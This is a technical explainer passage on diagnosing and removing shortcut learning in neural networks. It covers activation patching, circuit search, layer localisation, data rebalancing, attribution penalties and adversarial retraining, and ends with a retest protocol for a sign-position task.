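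To test whether particular heads affected the choice, the researchers used activation patching on Google's Gemma-4-26B. They ran each trial with the relational match as picture A and again as picture B, then copied one head's output from the second run into the first. Patching most heads had almost no effect. Patching a head in layer 28 of 30 moved the scores away from the relational match by about 1.0, and patching a head in layer 12 moved them towards it. In each of five other models, the head with the strongest relational effect was in the second half of the network. However, the correct letter differs between the two runs, so a late head that merely passed on a letter already chosen could produce the same effect.

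Minegishi and colleagues also set the strongest relational heads to zero and counted how often Gemma-4-26B chose the relational match:

| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50.0% | 100% |

The model therefore needed these heads to answer directly, at least in the 60 judgements behind each score. Ablation may have left it unable to use the pictures for its choice at all, because each trial ran in both orders and a model that gave the same letter every time would score exactly 50%. The 50% score does not show that the model switched to the simpler solution of matching objects, which should have pushed the score towards zero.

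When the model could reason in writing before answering, removing the heads made no difference. It reached the relational answer some other way, which the experiments did not trace. So an ablation result for direct answers may not apply when the same model reasons step by step.

The heads seem to matter beyond this task. Minegishi and colleagues tested two Gemma models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about hidden rules in coloured grids. Setting each model's three strongest relational heads to zero lowered the share of correct grid cells more than setting three random heads to zero, so the damage did not come merely from disturbing the network.

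The strongest models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the relational match every time in the original task. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do this with a simpler strategy, without grasping the relation, so they added a task in which the examples shared only the number of objects. On that task, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match 99.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and GPT-5.4 82.5%.

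They also found a possible shortcut in their own pictures. Each example contained objects of only one shape, and so did the relational match, but the competing picture mixed shapes. A model could choose the picture without mixed shapes, which is an absence rule, and ignore the pattern of colours and sizes. The researchers rebuilt the competing pictures with one shape each and retested six models. One model's score fell from 100% to 98.1% and the other five changed by 0.3 points or less, so these models had not depended on the shortcut.

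### Circuits and layers

Patching one part at a time can miss connections that matter only together, so researchers also search for whole circuits. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in vision transformers. They paired each photograph with a version in which software had replaced the main object with plausible background. They then went through the network's connections one by one, replacing the signal on each with the signal from the edited version. If the score for the correct class hardly changed, they left that connection out of the circuit. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the chosen class.

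The second picture determines what this search can find. Żukowska and colleagues deliberately kept the background the same, so connections that carry only background information have the same signal in both pictures, and the search leaves them out. Their circuits therefore cannot show whether the network also relies on the background. In the sign task, erasing the sign and keeping the filler would hide the absence rule in the same way, because the red detector would have the same activation in both pictures.

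The same method did find a shortcut with different pairs. CLIP models can misclassify a photograph when someone adds a misleading word to it. Żukowska and colleagues compared photographs with and without such words to find the circuit that carried the text. When they suppressed the signal in that circuit, large added words changed the answer 2.8% of the time instead of 39.1%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

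A circuit found in this way is probably not unique. When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, two circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of all the connections that appeared in either. They interpret this as redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. The network may therefore still use a connection that is missing from one circuit.

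Shortcuts are also spread over many layers, according to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, small photographs had a handwritten digit blended into a corner, and the digit matched the photograph's class in nearly all the training pictures. The researchers trained one network on these pictures and another on pictures with random digits, then tested both on pictures with random digits. They divided each network into six blocks of layers. For a small vision transformer, training all six blocks with the shortcut raised the error rate from 3.4% to 17.5%.

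To find out which blocks were responsible, the researchers built mixed networks. Each shared some blocks with one of the two original networks, and its remaining blocks were trained on the other kind of picture. Sharing any one block with the random-digit network, while training the other five with the shortcut, removed at most 49% of the extra errors. Sharing the first three blocks removed about 81%, even though the last three were still trained with the shortcut. The early blocks were therefore mainly responsible for making the digit available.

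The last block is a single layer that turns features into class scores. Sharing only this layer with the random-digit network removed almost none of the extra errors, since the first five blocks could still learn the shortcut. But when a mixed network shared its first five blocks with the shortcut-trained network and trained only its last layer on random digits, about 80% of the extra errors disappeared. Those five blocks must still have contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the shortcut-trained network's own last layer had not learned to use it.

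The location also depended on the cue. When the shortcut was a link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces, most of the encoding was in the fifth block instead of the second and third. A red square is a much simpler cue than gender, so the early layers would be a sensible place to look for it first in a deep network for the sign task.

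## Removing the shortcut and checking that it has gone

Retraining a network so that it no longer uses the absence rule also tests whether the rule caused its errors on conflict pictures. If it did, the retraining should remove those errors. For example, if the designers of the sign task retrain their network on pictures with randomly coloured fillers, and its accuracy on new conflict pictures rises from 6% to 95%, then the link between colour and answer probably caused the errors.

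Retraining also gives the network more training, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the designers can retrain a second copy for just as long on new pictures from the original program. If that copy also reaches 95%, the random colours did not cause the improvement.

A failed repair is harder to interpret. The diagnosis may be wrong, or the new pictures may still allow the shortcut. The network may also be unable to learn the relation even from good data, like the transformers that Lepori and colleagues trained from random weights on pairs of objects.

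### Filling the empty cells

The most direct repair is to draw new training pictures in which the filler's colour is independent of the objects' positions:

| | No red in the picture | Red in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sign above disc (correct answer: yes) | 2,500 pictures | 2,500 pictures |
| Sign below disc (correct answer: no) | 2,500 pictures | 2,500 pictures |

The absence rule now gets only half the pictures right. Of the 16 rules that depend only on the relation and red, only the relation rule still fits.

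*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also lists reweighting, which gives rare pictures more influence in training. In the version of the sign task with 200 exceptions, counting each exception 49 times would balance the table. But reweighting can't help when a cell has no pictures, and a network might simply memorise the 200 exceptions.

Breaking the link with red can leave another shortcut in place. Suppose the designers edit the old pictures instead of drawing new ones. They turn the filler red in half of the pictures with the sign above, and green in half of those with the sign below:

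| Filler | Sign above disc | Sign below disc |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Green | about 833 | 2,500 |
| Yellow or purple | about 1,667 | 0 |

The absence rule scores 50%, as intended. But yellow and purple still occur only when the answer is yes, so a rule that answers yes for those two colours and no otherwise gets about 67% right.

The editing can also create a new shortcut. Suppose the recoloured squares have slightly blurred edges. Blur is equally common with both answers, so it doesn't predict the answer by itself. But a network could answer yes whenever a square is either sharp and not red or blurred and red, and it would be right for all 10,000 pictures. The designers need to repeat the audit after the repair, using a small model that can combine features. They can prevent this shortcut by repainting every filler, including those that keep their colour.

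Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, faced the same problem with photographs. Their network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when people were in the photograph, but only 41.2% when they weren't. Covering the people in racket photographs with grey boxes would add examples of rackets without people, but every grey box would then indicate a racket. For this kind of data, they created equal numbers of edited photographs with and without rackets. They also measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of people and rackets being present or absent, using only unedited photographs so that a network could not score well by detecting the edits.

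Plumb and colleagues also studied patterns in which an object counts against an answer, as red does in the sign task. One network, for example, treated a cat as evidence that there was no tie. Only one of five earlier repair methods helped with such patterns, and only slightly. Plumb and colleagues' own method did better, but they acknowledge that its edits could reveal the answer. In their worked example, they added objects only to pictures that contained the target and removed objects only from pictures that did not.

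### When another shortcut remains

Removing one shortcut can make a network worse on some pictures. Suppose the filler in the sign task also tends to lie on the left when the answer is yes, and a network computes

score = 2·d + 3·c + 3·l

Here d, c and l are each 1 if the relation, the colour or the filler's location points to yes, and −1 if it points to no. When the sign is above and only the location is misleading, the score is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the network is right. If retraining with random colours removes the colour term and changes nothing else, the score becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the network is wrong because the colour no longer cancels out the misleading location.

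Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that this can happen in a simple linear model, although accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls. Experiments showed the same pattern with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the answer in training. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark as well raised accuracy on the worst combination to 98.2%. A single average would hide these opposite changes, so the designers should report a score for every combination.

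An edit that changes the correct answer but not the label can undo the repair. In the sign task, an editing program might accidentally move the sign below the disc in a picture labelled yes. Alavi imitated this error by pasting in a bird of the wrong kind. When the backgrounds were randomised but the watermark shortcut remained, introducing this error into 5% of the pictures lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 93.4% to 63.4%.

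How much of the network needs retraining depends on what it has already learned. The bird network had been pretrained on photographs, and retraining only its last layer gave 95.7% on the worst combination. Another network was trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four added shortcuts. Retraining only its last layer gave 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. Alavi concludes that this network had never learned to represent the animals themselves. Similarly, new output weights cannot repair a sign-task network that has a red detector but no information about heights.

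### Penalising attribution

Another approach keeps the training pictures but adds a penalty for relying on a region that should not matter. Hesse and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In a well-known collection, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions. The researchers made this pattern hold without exception by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A network could then use the presence of a patch as evidence for "benign" and its absence as evidence for "malignant".

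They used 1,168 training images and 524 test images, half of them benign, and a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained one model without a penalty, one with a penalty on presence, and one with a penalty on both presence and absence. The full penalty is

λ·( |A_b·P| / (|P| + 10⁻⁵) + |A_m·P| / (|P| + 10⁻⁵) )

A_b and A_m are the Integrated Gradients maps for the "benign" and "malignant" outputs. P is 1 for pixels in or near the patch and 0 elsewhere, so each fraction is roughly the average absolute attribution there. The small constant prevents division by zero when there is no patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the usual classification error.

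The presence penalty uses only the "benign" map, which is the map for the correct answer on every image with a patch. It counts that map's term twice to keep the total weight comparable.

The presence penalty can miss the patch for the same reason that the heat map for "no" missed red in network A. If the "benign" score is fixed and a patch only lowers the "malignant" score, the patch gets no attribution on the "benign" map. The presence penalty is then zero, even if the patch determines every answer. The full penalty also includes the patch's negative attribution on the "malignant" map.

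Hesse and colleagues tested the three models on images with patches in the same places as in training, without patches, and with patches on the malignant lesions instead. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs:

| Penalty | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

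Without a penalty, the model's predictions matched the patch almost perfectly. With the presence penalty, the model correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. It was therefore still using the missing patch as evidence of malignancy, even though the penalty had reduced the patch's attribution for "benign".

Penalising absence as well raised the score for malignant lesions with a patch from 0.17 to 0.43. However, adding a patch still changed the answer from right to wrong for at least 45% of malignant lesions, and it raised accuracy on benign lesions from 0.74 to 0.91. Both effects show the patch moving answers towards "benign", so the penalty had weakened the shortcut without removing it.

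On images without patches, Hesse and colleagues' penalised model leaned towards "malignant", as expected if it used the absence rule. It was right for 0.74 of benign and 0.88 of malignant lesions, compared with 0.84 and 0.77 for a model trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their penalty removed the bias because both models averaged 0.81 on these images, but the averages don't show that the models made different errors.

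The researchers did not report how the unbiased model performed on images with patches, so some of the gap between 0.59 and 0.81 could come from the patch being distracting.

They repeated the experiment with the bias in only 50% of the training images, and again with a vision transformer:

| Penalty | Weaker bias, no patches | Weaker bias, patches on malignant lesions | Transformer, no patches | Transformer, patches on malignant lesions |
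|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Presence only | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Presence and absence | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

With the weaker bias, all three models scored about the same on images without patches, and the shortcut was visible only on images with patches on malignant lesions. For the transformer, penalising absence raised the score on those patched images by 0.04, compared with 0.18 in the original experiment.

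The method also needs information that is often unavailable. Someone has to know about the patch and mark its location in every image. The researchers tried values of λ between 1 and 10,000 and kept the one that worked best on unbiased data, but someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have such data. Choosing λ by accuracy on images with the original bias would favour no penalty, since the model trained without one scored 0.99. Anyone who can add patches to malignant training images can instead fill the empty cell directly.

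### Attacking a rule instead of an answer

An adversarial attack causes a network to give a wrong answer by changing a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers can then retrain the network on the altered pictures with their correct labels. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) adapted this technique to target the network's reasoning as well as its answer.

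One method starts with a rule, such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". It trains linear probes on the network's hidden layers to detect red and octagonal shapes. An attack then searches for a small change to a picture that makes the probes and the network's answer violate the rule. For example, the probes may still detect a red octagon while the network no longer answers "stop sign". Finally, the method retrains the network on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, leaving the probes unchanged.

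To create a shortcut, they added a rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels to pictures of traffic signs, with a different colour for each type of sign. They compared their attack with an ordinary one that targets only the answer. As a control, they also reversed their attack, so that it made the network comply with the rules more. The table gives F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1, on the original pictures:

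| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attack | Attack that breaks the rules | Reversed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Four of the five networks recovered substantially, and the fifth, M3, had hardly relied on the rectangle before retraining. But the reversed attack worked almost as well as the intended one, so targeting the rules added at most about 0.02. Most of the benefit must have come from something the three kinds of retraining shared. If the clean pictures used for retraining had no rectangles, they alone could explain much of it. Retraining only on clean pictures would test this.

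The rules also concerned the shape, colour and symbol of a single sign. Applying the method to the sign task would require a probe for "above", and training that probe properly requires pictures from all four cells, which the designers could use to retrain the network instead. Dankworth and colleagues also warn that a network can satisfy a rule trivially. If the probes never detect a red octagon, the network never violates the stop-sign rule, even if it uses only the rectangle.

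### The retest

For the sign task, a retest could proceed as follows:

1. Repeat the audit on the repaired training pictures, looking for combinations of features and traces of editing.
2. Train several networks on these pictures from different starting weights. Train a control group for just as long on pictures from the original program.
3. Draw new test pictures for all four cells and score each cell separately. Nobody should have used these pictures to make the repair or choose its settings.
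4. Add a red square beside the filler and count how many answers change. Do the same with a yellow square.
5. Test every other rule that the audit found, alone and in combination with colour.

The scores from the third step have different meanings depending on their pattern:

| Agreement pictures | Conflict pictures | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Red no longer decides the answer. |
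| High | Low | The network still follows red, or another cue linked to it. |
| High | In between | The repair weakened the shortcut, or fixed only one of the two conflict cells. |
| About 50% | About 50% | The network has lost the shortcut but has not learned the relation. |
| Low | High | The repair went too far, and the network now treats red as evidence for yes. |

If both scores are high and the control group still fails on conflict pictures, the diagnosis was probably right. If the control group passes too, something other than the repaired pictures caused the improvement.

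When both scores are about 50%, the designers should check accuracy on the repaired training pictures. High accuracy means the network has memorised them. If accuracy is low too, the network has not fitted the relation, and it may need a different design, longer training or pretraining.

Red can still have some influence when both scores are high. A network that weighs height against colour goes wrong on conflict pictures only when the sign and the disc are close in height. If few test pictures have them that close, the score for conflict pictures will hardly show the problem. The designers should include many pictures in which the sign is only just above or below the disc, and repeat the added-squares test on those pictures.
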